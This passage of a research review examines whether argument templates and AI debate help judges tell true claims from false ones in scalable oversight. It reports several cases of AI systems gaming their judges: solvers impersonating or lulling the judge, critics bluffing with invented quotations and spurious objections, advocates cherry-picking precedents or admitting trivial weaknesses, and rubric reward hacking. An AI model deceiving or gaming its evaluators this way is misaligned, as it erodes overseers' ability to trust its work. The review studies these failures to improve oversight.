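Irrelevant detail can sway people as well. In 2008 the psychologist Deena Weisberg and her colleagues asked people to rate explanations of psychological findings. One finding was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble switching to someone else's point of view. The bad one, that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know, only repeated the finding. Some participants also read that brain scans had linked the effect to circuits in the frontal lobe, which added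 nothing to either explanation. Mentioning the scans made the bad explanations more satisfying to 81 novices and 22 neuroscience students. It didn't do so for 48 experts, who found the good explanations less satisfying when the scans were mentioned.

Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*, repeated the study online with 430 people. The neuroscience again raised ratings among people with little expertise, though it did not clearly help bad explanations more than good ones. Template designers should worry more about how leniently people rated the bad explanations. These explained nothing, yet they averaged 0.20 on a scale from −3 to +3, compared with 0.89 for good ones, and some experts gave them two or three points.

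The neuroscience effect is not large or reliable. When Väth and colleagues tested one item on 887 students over the years, the brain scans lowered the good explanation's average rating from 0.83 to 0.28, on a scale from −2 to +2, and hardly changed the bad one's. In a meta-analysis by Bennett and McLaughlin, covering 60 experiments and 13,800 people, the effect among laypeople was mild. The effect is weaker on jury verdicts than on how satisfied people feel, which is relevant because a judge of AI arguments has to give verdicts. Pictures of brains seem to have even less effect. In *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013) ran ten experiments with nearly 2,000 people and found that a brain image adds little or nothing to a text's credibility.

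A template usually makes an argument longer, and length has its own effect on readers. In *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, a study of 322 people, Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015) found that longer explanations were more satisfying, and that neuroscience separately added to satisfaction. They also asked 255 people to choose between a good and a bad explanation. Most chose well, but *Idea Technology and Ideology* reports that they had trouble when only the bad explanation contained neuroscience. *People’s explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* lists other preferences that have little to do with accuracy, such as for explanations that include more causes or an empty label for the thing being explained. An AI trained on people's approval could learn to appeal to all of these preferences in its paragraph about the mechanism.

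### Explaining it yourself

Writing an explanation of a mechanism can also make the writer less confident. In *The misunderstood limits of folk science* (2002), Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. The participants then wrote a step-by-step explanation of how a device worked and rated their understanding again. Their ratings fell because they had discovered gaps they hadn't known about. Rozenblit and Keil called the original overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth.

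In 2013 Philip Fernbach and colleagues reported the same fall when people explained how political policies would work, and also reported that these people's opinions became less extreme. Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio tried to repeat this in three preregistered studies, published in 2021. People again said they understood the policies less well after explaining them, but their opinions stayed as extreme as before.

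These results would favour templates if human experts were filling them in. An expert who has to write down how street lights prevent burglary might notice that she doesn't know. A language model may not become less confident in the same way, and even if it does, an AI trained to win has no reason to share its doubts. Someone who only reads the finished mechanism doesn't get the benefit of trying to write it, and may feel they understand the subject better than before.

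One way to use the finding is to have the judge write down how the lights would have reduced burglary, and what else might have reduced it, before seeing the AI's argument. Cai and colleagues tested something similar by telling ten of their AI judges to work out their own answer before looking at the one they had to judge. The share of wrong answers that these judges rejected rose by 13 per cent on average, compared with judging the same persuasive explanations without this instruction, though the change varied widely between models.

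### A precedent for either side

An AI advocate that can choose any past case can usually find one that supports its claim. Suppose 30 towns brightened their street lights. Burglary would then fall sharply in 21 of them if brighter lights prevent it, and in three by coincidence if they have no effect. The AI can cite a supportive town either way, so the judge can't learn from that example alone whether lights work. A town the judge picked at random would support the claim 70 per cent of the time if lights work and 10 per cent of the time if they don't, a likelihood ratio of seven.

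A precedent is better evidence when there were few cases to choose from. If only five towns had tried brighter lights, and each had a 10 per cent chance of a coincidental fall, there would be a 59 per cent chance of finding no supportive precedent. But a language model is trained on accounts of more towns than any council officer has read about, so it seldom has few cases to choose from. It can also invent a town, just as chatbots have invented legal cases that lawyers then cited, but it can often find a real one.

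Reference-class forecasting was designed for this problem. It grew out of work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, and planners use it to predict the cost of railways and other large projects. The forecaster chooses a class of similar past projects, starts from the record of how all of them turned out, and then adjusts for whatever is special about the new project. A template based on this method would require the AI to report that burglary fell sharply in only three of the 30 towns, rather than let it cite one town as a precedent.

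The AI could still choose the class. Suppose four of the 30 towns are small, and two of the three successes are among them. The AI could describe the town it is arguing about as small and report a success rate of one half instead of one tenth. Someone arguing the other side could leave out the small towns and report one success in 26, and both figures would be correct. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. No formula solves it, because the cases in a narrower class are more like the new case, but there are fewer of them.

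A rule can reduce this freedom, however. The judge could define the class before the AI looks at any outcomes, just as the judge in Glazer and Rubinstein's example sorted the five studies into groups before the advocate chose two. The template could also require the figures for both a broad class and a narrow one. If they differ as much as one half and one tenth, the judge at least knows that the result depends mostly on the choice of class.

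In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) measured how far an AI judge's decision depended on which advocate was arguing. They used appeal cases in which the judges had disagreed, partly because even conscientious people with access to every precedent can reach opposite conclusions. AI advocates of varying skill argued both sides of five such cases each from the United States, from England and Wales, and from Ireland. Because competent judges had reached both conclusions, the researchers treated neither as the right answer. Many arguments on both sides of such a case would satisfy a template.

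Citing a source seems to make an argument slightly more persuasive. O’Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don’t Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, combined 1,149 studies of 30 choices that a persuader might face. Naming sources had an average correlation (r) with persuasion of 0.07 across 13 studies. If half of all readers are persuaded overall, this means that roughly 53.5 per cent are persuaded when sources are named and 46.5 per cent when they aren't. *Argumentation Explicitness And Persuasive Effect* (1998) raises the possibility that advocates avoid spelling out their support because they fear it will make them less convincing, but the evidence suggests that they needn't worry.

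The amount of evidence made more difference, with an r of 0.23 across 31 studies. It was one of only two choices among the 30 that O'Keefe and Hoeken would expect to help nearly every time. Strong arguments were more persuasive than weak ones, with an r of 0.19, but that effect was less consistent. These figures suggest that an AI could gain about as much by adding a precedent as by improving its argument. They come from different sets of studies, though, so they don't prove that people care more about the quantity of evidence than its quality.

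### Weaknesses worth admitting

As in the knuckle example, the AI can name something that hardly matters as its weakest link. In the street light case, it might write: "Some victims never report a burglary, so the police figures are incomplete. But nothing suggests that people became less likely to report burglaries once the lights went up." This is a fair point, and it sounds candid. But if reporting had dropped by 5 per cent, the true fall in burglaries would still have been about 30 per cent instead of 33. The AI left out a far more serious weakness, that burglary fell just as much in towns that kept their old lights, which reduces the effect of the new lights to zero.

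A false entry in this part can mislead more than an ordinary omission, because to call something the weakest link is to say that every other step is at least as strong. Suppose the conclusion depends on five separate steps, with chances of being wrong of 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent. The chance that all five hold is

0.98 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.50 ≈ 0.34

Now the AI names the second step as the weakest and honestly puts its risk at 5 per cent. A judge who believes this will assume that no step has a higher risk, and will calculate that the argument holds with a probability of at least 0.95⁵, or 77 per cent. A judge who had been told nothing about weak links would have no reason to make that calculation.

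Persuasion researchers have compared one-sided messages with two-sided ones, which also mention the opposing case. On average, the two are equally persuasive. O'Keefe and Hoeken found a mean r of −0.002 across 107 studies with 20,111 people. But they expect a new study's result to fall between about −0.28 and 0.27, so two-sided messages are sometimes considerably more persuasive and sometimes less.

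Part of the variation depends on whether the writer refutes the objection. Outside advertising, messages that raise an objection and refute it tend to be more credible and more persuasive than one-sided messages, while those that leave it unanswered tend to be less persuasive and no more credible. The AI's note about unreported burglaries follows the more persuasive pattern, because its second sentence answers the doubt raised in the first.

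A designer could therefore forbid the AI to answer its own objection. That would remove the version of the weakest link that most reliably helps a persuader, but it would also stop an AI with a true claim from explaining why an obvious worry is mistaken. It might be better to let someone else, such as an opposing AI, choose the weakness and then let the first AI reply.

Disclosure can also change the rest of what the speaker says. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people guess the value of the coins in a jar. The guessers saw the jar briefly and from a distance, and got advice from someone who had examined it closely. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. When these advisers knew the guesser would learn about their incentive, they exaggerated more. Guessers who learned about the incentive discounted the advice, but not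 by enough, and their guesses were worse than those of people who had not learned about it.

Cain and his colleagues suggested two reasons why advisers exaggerated. Advisers may have felt entitled to exaggerate once they had warned the guesser, and they may also have been making up for the discount they expected. The second reason applies more easily to an AI trained on approval. If admitting a weakness makes the judge trust it less, training will favour arguments that regain that trust by overstating something else. The comparison is loose, because a conflict of interest is a reason to distrust the speaker, while a weak link is a reason to doubt one step of the argument. But in both cases the listener has to decide how much to discount, and the guessers did this badly even when the incentive was simple and they knew about it.

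### A pattern that models follow anyway

When a person states a claim, supports it and addresses an objection, a reader may reasonably suppose that some thought went into the argument. Models produce this sequence unprompted. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared essays by people and by five leading models on the same questions, taken from debates in the *New York Times* and the *Boston Review*. A model labelled the role of each paragraph. In the *Times* debates, a claim followed by support and then a rebuttal made up 6.3% of sequences of three consecutive paragraphs in the models' essays, compared with 2.3% in the human ones. In the longer *Boston Review* essays, the figures were 2.7% and 0.9%.

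The pattern is still uncommon, but models use it about three times as often as people do. A template that requires a reason and an answer to an objection therefore requires something models already tend to write. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports a similar difference in content. Essays written by models contain more statistical and logical arguments than people's, and they cite expert opinion, which people seldom do. People draw more on their own experience. If a judge has learned from human writing to treat statistics and expert opinion as signs of careful work, the judge can no longer rely on those signs.

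The models in Kim and colleagues' study also used similar supporting points on opposite sides. One essay argued for allowing doping in sport because current tests favour wealthy athletes who can afford drugs that escape detection. Another argued against allowing it because wealthy nations would have access to better drugs. Across essays on opposite sides, about 13 per cent of the models' supporting points overlapped substantially, against 6.5 per cent of the human writers'. Less than 1 per cent were equivalent in either group, so models mostly adapt a shared idea to fit the conclusion instead of repeating it. The same fact can properly support different conclusions, but a judge learns little from a sensible supporting point if the model would also have used it for the other side.

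One difference between people's and models' arguments favours templates. People in these debates often named a specific case, such as the flood damage from Hurricane Sandy, while models tended to write that "research indicates" something or to appeal to a general principle. Kim and colleagues say such general arguments are hard to prove wrong. Requiring a named precedent would at least push models towards cases that a reader could look up.

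Automatic evaluators, however, seem to favour the habit. Kim and colleagues matched 550 pairs of essays in which a person and a model made the same main argument. Five of six evaluators preferred the model's essay in at least 89 per cent of the debates. The sixth, a reward model trained on creative writing, showed no clear preference. Kim and colleagues did not test whether the essays were accurate, and the evaluators may have been responding to style more than to structure. Even so, training a model with one of the five would probably produce more essays of the same kind.

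### What true claims gain

Explanations make true claims more convincing as well as false ones. In Cai and colleagues' study, they made judges more trusting but did not clearly change how well the judges told true claims from false ones. A defender of templates can therefore reply that such judges only need a stricter threshold for accepting claims.

The damage done by the extra trust depends on how many of the claims are false. Based on the averages in the table above, the justifications would lower the judges' accuracy from 49 to 41 per cent if one in five answers were right, and from 60 to 59 per cent if half were right, but would raise it from 70 to 76 per cent if four in five were right. So the same template might help when a model is usually right and do harm when it is usually wrong, or when someone has trained it to defend whatever it says.

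Making judges stricter works to some extent. Cai and colleagues added a sentence to the instructions of ten judges, telling them to be conservative about accepting answers. With the persuasive explanations still attached, the share of wrong answers that the judges rejected rose by 25 per cent on average, and they still accepted more right answers than they had without explanations. But the effect varied between judges. The added sentence raised one model's rejection of wrong answers by 22.7 percentage points and lowered another's by 1.0.

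Templates may also reduce a problem with free prose, which is that wrong answers can seem more convincing when the answer and its explanation are written together. In most of the experiment, the judges saw the two separately, and explanations raised the average rating of wrong answers by about 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers merged them, the increase was between 0.20 and 0.23. Right answers also gained more from merging, so it may only have made the judges even more trusting. Still, anyone who blames templates for making false claims convincing has to compare them with free prose, which can contain the same mechanisms, precedents and admissions without labels.

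A fixed set of criteria can also make a judge more consistent. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested the consistency of AI judges by having them compare pairs of answers in both orders. Contradictions were 16.1 per cent less common when the judges wrote out their own criteria first, though consistent verdicts can still be wrong. These criteria set what the judge looks for rather than what the argument must contain, but a template might have a similar effect by giving the judge the same points to check in every argument.

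Another limitation of the evidence against templates is that much of it comes from situations where nobody checked the parts. The studies that O'Keefe and Hoeken collected measured changes in people's beliefs, attitudes, intentions or behaviour, not how well people could tell sound arguments from unsound ones. An AI's precedent about street lights would help a false claim less if the judge had to phone the other town before deciding.

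Cai and colleagues' experiment fits this defence less well. Their judges had the image and could have checked every explanation against it. They made some use of it, since replacing it with a blank image made them worse at telling right answers from wrong ones in 40 of 44 comparisons. They also detected a problem when the attached reasoning was about a different question, and rejected most of the wrong answers along with more than half of the right ones. But they failed to catch explanations that fitted the answer but not the image.

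## The view that checking matters more than form

A phone call to a neighbouring town would have exposed the flaw in the claim about street lights, because burglary fell there too. People who hold the third view of templates think that checks like this are what make arguments harder to game. In their view, an opponent finds the flaw, the judge verifies it, and a template helps only if it makes verifying easier. For example, if a template required the AI to list similar towns without new lights, the judge would know which towns to phone.

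Suppose a judge has an hour, and each check has a 20 per cent chance of exposing a false claim, independently of the others. If the AI writes vague prose and each check takes 20 minutes, the judge can make three and will expose 1 − 0.8³, or 49 per cent, of false claims. If a template cuts each check to five minutes, the judge can make twelve and will expose 1 − 0.8¹², or 93 per cent, but a judge who makes no checks will expose none with or without the template.

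Experiments on AI debate offer a test, because researchers can add or remove an opponent while keeping the rules about the arguments the same.

### Quotations that a program can check

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training AI by debate. They hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie. In a small experiment, the judge was an image classifier that tried to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. Two debaters argued for different digits and took turns choosing the pixels. They could lie about the digit but not about the pixels. The judge was right 89 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent when the pixels were random.

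Written arguments did worse at first. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues asked people questions about long texts they hadn't read in full, and showed them arguments that others had written for the right answer and for a wrong one. Passages that people had picked out of the text helped the readers, but the arguments did not make them more accurate, and neither did a second round of counterarguments.

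In two later studies, the judges could not see the text, but debaters who had read it could quote from it. Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) used human debaters. Their judges were right 84 per cent of the time after a debate and 74 per cent after hearing a single consultant. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) used AI debaters. Human judges were right 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without help, and AI judges 76 per cent, compared with 48 per cent.

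The quotations in Khan's study worked much like a required part of an argument that comes with a check. A program searched the text for each quotation and marked it as verified only if the words matched exactly. A debater could still invent a passage, but the judge would see that it had failed the check without having to search the text.

The program could not check whether a quotation was relevant. A debater could quote a character's lie as though it were true, or stop just before the sentence that changed the meaning. Consultants could quote the text too, and in Michael's study about half of the judges' errors in human consultancies happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. In a debate, an opponent who has read the same text can quote the missing sentence.

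### When a critic helps

Debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage, which suggests that the debaters had helped partly by supplying evidence from it. Elasky and colleagues therefore showed their judges the whole problem and the proposed answer. They used 976 programming tasks and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. One copy of a model solved the problem and defended its answer, another copy criticised it, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right.

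The researchers also reviewed transcripts to see how often judges who reached the right verdict had worked through the problem themselves.

| Debaters / judge | Task | Gain from debate over consultancy | Judge checked, without critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
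| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

The differences in the last two rows could be due to chance, and the gain in the first row fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions. In the three pairings where debate helped, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong answers and about as many right ones, so they were better at telling the two apart.

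Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps only when it is better than the judge at recognising a right answer and the judge treats its criticism as a claim to verify. In the two pairings without a gain, the critic was no better than the judge. The judges also checked less often when a critic was present, and tended to summarise the critic's opinion as if it were testimony.

Because both conditions failed together, the experiment can't show which one matters more. The successful judges may also have simply copied the critic's scores, since their own came within three points of them. The transcripts suggest that they did check, but showing that checking caused the gain would require giving the same judge the same criticism and varying only whether the judge checks.

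Rebuttals rarely changed the verdict in the three successful pairings. Judges who saw only the opening statements agreed with judges who saw the full debate 94 to 99 per cent of the time. On the programming tasks, a second consultant could not replace the critic because it only added more advocacy.

The useful criticisms were often very specific. On a programming task, the critic might name an input that makes the program fail, and on a puzzle, an example grid that the proposed rule gets wrong. The judge can check either in a few steps, and an honest critic can find one only if the answer is wrong. On the third view, a template should require this sort of criticism, although Elasky and colleagues let their critics argue however they liked.

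The gpt-oss judges did much less of their own assessment once the transcript contained someone else's. A template that requires a "weakest link" paragraph might have the same effect on a judge, because the paragraph makes it look as though someone has already checked the argument for flaws.

### The same rules with and without an opponent

Two studies with human judges separate the effect of having an opponent from the effect of the argument's form. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, debaters faced an opponent and consultants did not, but both worked from the same kind of reference material and had to cite it. The 68 judges, half of them sceptical of mainstream views on COVID-19, assessed claims about the disease. Their accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent over 448 debates and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent over 448 consultancies.

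The paper's breakdown of the consultancies implies that people ended up agreeing with the consultant 84 per cent of the time when it argued for the truth and 63 per cent of the time when it didn't. When people began with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, they gave up the right answer in half of the sessions. The consultant's citations were not enough to prevent this. Citations protect people only if they follow them to check the claims.

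Carro and colleagues chose ten technologies that few people know about, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each participant picked one of two statements, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and picked again. Debaters and consultants had to argue from a consistent general position, so that they could not blur the two statements. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after debate. After consultancy, it fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a change that could be due to chance.

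The rise after debate is statistically significant, but the group started below the 50 per cent that guessing would give. The percentages correspond to 38 and 53 right answers from 92 people, and 53 out of 92 is not clearly better than guessing. Another group, which read debates before discussing them, improved from 52 to 63 per cent, but that rise was not significant after correction for multiple tests, and the discussion brought no further improvement.

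These results support the third view's claim about opponents better than its claim about verification. Carro and colleagues' participants knew little about the technologies and had to judge mainly by how well each argument held up against the other. If their judgments really improved, an opponent can help a judge who can check very little.

Results for AI judges in the same study were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85 to 79 per cent, which could be chance, and that of the small model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72 to 48 per cent. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, whereas the larger models had probably learned most of the facts in training. That does not explain why Gemma got so much worse. It may have been too weak to evaluate the arguments, and so favoured whichever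 sounded better.

### Training against a critic

The debaters in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues and by Carro and colleagues were models that had not been trained to persuade the judge. Kenton and colleagues did train theirs to do so, on competition mathematics. They trained one model to play both the solver and the critic, and kept a weaker judge fixed. The solver was rewarded for the judge's votes in its favour, and the critic for the remaining votes. In the baseline, which had no critic, the solver began impersonating the judge.

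With a critic, the judge's verdicts tracked the truth for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent for the baseline and 77.3 per cent for training on the correct answers. It then stayed near its peak, while the baseline's fell. This lasting accuracy matters more than the small gain in peak accuracy over the baseline, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and stop training there.

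The solver appears to have gamed the judge by writing in a way that led it to check less. During the baseline run, the judge's assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and increasingly repeated the solver's steps. The judge itself had not changed, so the cause must have been the solver's writing. With a critic present, the judge still worked through the solutions late in training.

Part of the delay in gaming may simply reflect slower training. To keep the two-player training stable, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter, and only half of each batch trained the solver. The solver therefore had less training on the judge's approval at each step, so a comparison at equal steps makes debate look better than it should.

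Debate also did no better than the baseline in preliminary runs where the critic did not train alongside the solver, or where the rules allowed a draw. Kenton and colleagues describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) in which the solver's answers improved but the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections.

Kenton and colleagues tried two sets of instructions for the critic. The first was in effect a small template, which required the critic to put truth before winning and either name the single error that changes the answer or confirm that the solution is right. The second required it to present the strongest evidence against the solution. After training, the rewards had overridden the template and both critics behaved the same way, rarely conceding and often quibbling over the wording of the problem.

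### The word limit

Even so, debate training needed a rule about form to succeed. The critic had a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and lost reward in proportion to any excess. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards long answers. Kenton and colleagues think that the players in debate training will learn to game the judge unless some rule restrains them.

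This is the best evidence from debate that a rule of form can matter under optimisation pressure. However, Kenton and colleagues describe the runs without a limit as preliminary and report no accuracy figures for them. The critic had a length limit, but the solver did not. A length limit also differs from a template that requires a mechanism and a precedent, because it adds nothing to the argument and only reduces the room for persuasion. In that respect it resembles Barstad's short list of permitted arguments.

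The third view can explain why it worked. A judge can check one objection in 100 words far more easily than a dozen objections in 2,000. In one debate, the solver claimed to have found the smallest value of an expression. The critic replied in fewer than 100 words that this value was impossible, because it required a certain equation to have three positive roots and the equation had only one real root. The judge could test that point directly and ruled against the solver.

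However, some errors take more than 150 words to explain. A critic who has to show why an entire method doesn't apply may only have room to assert it, which makes a correct critic hard to tell from a bluffing one. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this drawback and would like a less restrictive way to keep the game balanced. Even with the 150-word limit, the critic turned to bold type and emphatic language and sometimes won more than it should have, although the solver's accuracy held up.

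When the researchers weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words, the critic learned to bluff and routinely invented quotations from the solution. A program like the one in Khan's study could have caught the fabrications. Kenton and colleagues instead let the solver reply, and accuracy nearly returned to what debate had achieved with the stronger judge. So rebuttals can help when the critic has learned to lie and the judge is poor at noticing, even though they added nothing in Elasky and colleagues' tests.

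Making the judge better at checking might help more than changing what the critic may write. When Kenton and colleagues rewarded a critic for classifying solutions correctly, it learned to do so. When they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the right verdict, it improved only slowly because it had trouble getting the judge to accept that verdict.

### Flaws that nobody can find

An opponent may know that an argument is wrong but be unable to find the flaw. Suppose an AI claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two 300-digit primes. Both debaters can use a quick test to learn that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal its factors. The first AI splits the possible factors, up to the square root of the number, into ten ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. Nine of these claims are true and one is false. To find the false one, the opponent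 would have to factor the number, and widely used encryption depends on how hard that is.

If the opponent must choose one of the ten ranges to challenge, it picks the one containing the flaw a tenth of the time. The first AI can then split that range into ten more. After three rounds, the opponent has a one in a thousand chance of having picked the flawed range every time. The judge still sees nothing wrong with an argument that both debaters could identify as wrong.

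Beth Barnes described this as the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, after it had come up in experiments with human debaters. It also affects templates, because an AI that has to name its weakest link can honestly say that all ten ranges look equally safe.

### Putting a probability on every step

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way around this. One AI, the prover, makes the case. The other, the estimator, only has to say how likely each step is to be true, and doesn't have to find the flaw.

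1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives the probability that the answer is yes.
2. The prover says whether that probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims that together settle it.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on each other. It might say that exactly one of the ten is false and that each is equally likely to be the one.
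4. A scoring rule compares the estimator's old probability for the claim with the one that its new answers imply. The prover gains the difference if it named the direction correctly and loses it otherwise. Whatever the prover gains, the estimator loses.
5. The prover chooses a subclaim, and the process repeats from step 2. The last claim must be simple enough for a person to judge, and that person's verdict takes the place of the estimator's new answers in the final comparison.

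In the example of the large number, the estimator says that the number is almost certainly not prime, and that each range has a 90 per cent chance of containing no factor. The prover doesn't know where the factor is, so it picks a range and says that 90 per cent is too low. Suppose a person could now look inside that range. Nine times in ten it contains no factor, and the prover gains 0.1. One time in ten it does, and the prover loses 0.9. The average gain is

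0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

The prover gets nothing for hiding the flaw, and the estimator loses nothing by failing to find it.

An honest prover can still win. If a claim is true and the estimator keeps labeling it false, the prover can trace the error to a claim that a person can see is true. The stakes increase every round, so the prover's gain at the end outweighs any earlier losses.

This works like a template with a check built in. The prover has to supply subclaims, commit to a direction and choose where to go next, and each round tests what it supplies. An ordinary template also lets the AI making the argument decide which weakness to admit. This method removes that flaw by having the opponent assign a risk to every step and requiring the prover to show where that risk is wrong.

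### What the guarantee assumes

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the estimator can, on average, match a dishonest prover without vastly more computing power. For an honest prover to succeed, its argument must also be stable, meaning that if each subclaim's probability of being wrong is at most ε, the conclusion's is at most ρ × ε, where ρ is fairly small.

Their example is the claim that most studies of a drug show that it works. If two-thirds of the studies do, a quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. If a quarter were wrong, and each was equally likely to be among them, each would have a 1/4 probability of being wrong and the conclusion would certainly fail. The conclusion's probability of failing is four times that of each study, so ρ is 4. In an argument with ten steps that all have to hold, if each step fails a tenth of the time and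 no two fail together, the conclusion always fails, so ρ is 10.

The difference compounds over several rounds. The number of debates needed before training gets a useful signal grows roughly as ρ to the power of the number of rounds. With three rounds, that is 64 for the claim about the drug and 1,000 for the ten-step argument.

The protocol tends to reject arguments that aren't stable. A false argument still loses, but so may a true one that needs every step to hold, such as a long mathematical proof or a legal case that depends on one signature. For mathematics, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could supply proofs that a computer can check, and keep prover-estimator debate for fuzzier evidence.

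The guarantee for an honest prover also assumes that the prover can answer every subclaim it makes. The number of subclaims in each round must be small, because the estimator's work grows exponentially with that number. The theory treats the human verdict in the last round as correct, so a mistake that people commonly make would not be caught. It also concerns averages over many questions, so the verdict on any particular question can still be wrong. It describes what the best strategies achieve, but real training may not find them. The result is a theorem, and experiments with language models still have to show whether the protocol works in practice.

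### Agreement and passed checks

Two other protocols from 2026 divide the checking differently. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had two models work together on 620 expert-level questions where they had disagreed and one was right. In each turn, both models had to identify the crux, the premise or step their disagreement depended on, and then keep their own answer or adopt the other's. After at most five turns, a much weaker model gave the final answer.

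The weak judges were right 62.1 per cent of the time with this method, 57.0 per cent when they read independent arguments from the two models, and 49.2 per cent after a standard debate in which neither side could change its answer. These judges therefore did worse when the models attacked each other in a standard debate than when the models argued separately. This counts against assuming that an opponent always helps the judge, though it fits Elasky and colleagues' condition that the judge must be able to verify what it hears.

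The judges checked very little under the collaborative method either. In the cases that Jiang and colleagues report, the models agreed 607 times and the judge adopted their answer 605 times. The models had checked the answers between themselves moderately well. The better model in each pair was right on 64.6 per cent of these questions by itself, and the agreed answers were slightly less accurate than that, although a judge would not know which model was better.

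Jiang and colleagues assume that the models are honest and acknowledge that the method is vulnerable if they are not. Relying on that assumption would be risky when training models on the judge's approval. Two models that have learned that agreement wins approval could agree on anything and fill in the part about the crux with whatever makes the agreement look justified.

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, leave the final checking to the judge. In their example, an AI claims that a conference schedule has no clashes. The organiser first lists every requirement, for example that Lee's keynote and panel must not overlap. The organiser then picks one at random, asks the AI for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. One failed check is enough to reject the schedule.

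A running score starts at 1, and each passed check multiplies it by 1/q, where a false claim has a probability of at most q of passing the check. The judge accepts the claim once the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the acceptable risk of approving a false claim. For a risk of 5 per cent, the score must reach 20. If false claims fail each check at least half the time, each pass doubles the score, and five passes take it to 32. Answers that only clarify the argument don't change the score, so a completed template would not raise it until the judge had checked something in it.

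As long as the figure for q is right, the false acceptance rate cannot exceed 5 per cent whatever the AI says, even if training on the judge's approval makes the AI more persuasive.

The calculation also allows for human error. Suppose the judge carries out each check correctly 90 per cent of the time and, in the worst case, accepts the claim whenever a check goes wrong. A false claim then has at most a 1 − 0.9 × 0.5, or 55 per cent, chance of passing each check, and the judge needs six checks instead of five. If the AI always answers adequately, a true claim has at least a 0.9⁶, or 53 per cent, chance of passing all six. Adding checks rejects more false claims but gives the judge more chances to reject a true one by mistake.

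| Protocol | What the AI must supply | Who checks | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prover-estimator debate | Subclaims, and where the opponent's estimate is wrong | The opponent at each step, then a person at the end | Stable arguments and sound human verdicts |
| Disagreement resolution | The crux, and a decision to keep or change the answer | The two models | Honest models |
| Acceptance by passed checks | Whatever details the judge asks for | The judge | A known chance that each check exposes a false claim |

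Random checks save effort only when a false claim would fail a large share of them. If a schedule has 20 requirements and breaks one, a random check misses the problem 95 per cent of the time, and the organiser would need 59 passed checks in a row to reach a score of 20. Checking all 20 requirements once would be quicker and would show for certain whether the schedule meets them.

Zhang and colleagues also ran simulations on hard exam questions, with a second AI as the judge. For some pairs of models, the answers the judge accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest, but for others they were not. The theorem requires a task that supplies the value of q, as a complete list of requirements does, and the claim about street lights has no such list. A judge who phoned ten towns and heard nothing suspicious would still not know how likely ten calls were to expose the claim if it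 was false.

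## Whether models trained on a template learn to fill it emptily

Nobody can check by hand the facts in each of the thousands of arguments that a model writes during training, so developers usually have a second model mark each argument against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. A developer who trained a model on an argument template would in effect be using such a rubric, with marks for including a mechanism, a precedent and a weakest link. Experiments on rubric training are therefore the closest available test of how training would change the way a model fills in a template.

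Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used a standard form of the reward. A marking model, called the verifier, decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weight of the criteria met as a share of the total weight:

R = (w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₙgₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Here w is a criterion's weight, and g is 1 if the verifier marks the criterion as met and 0 if not. If a criterion describes a fault, the answer gets the weight for avoiding it.

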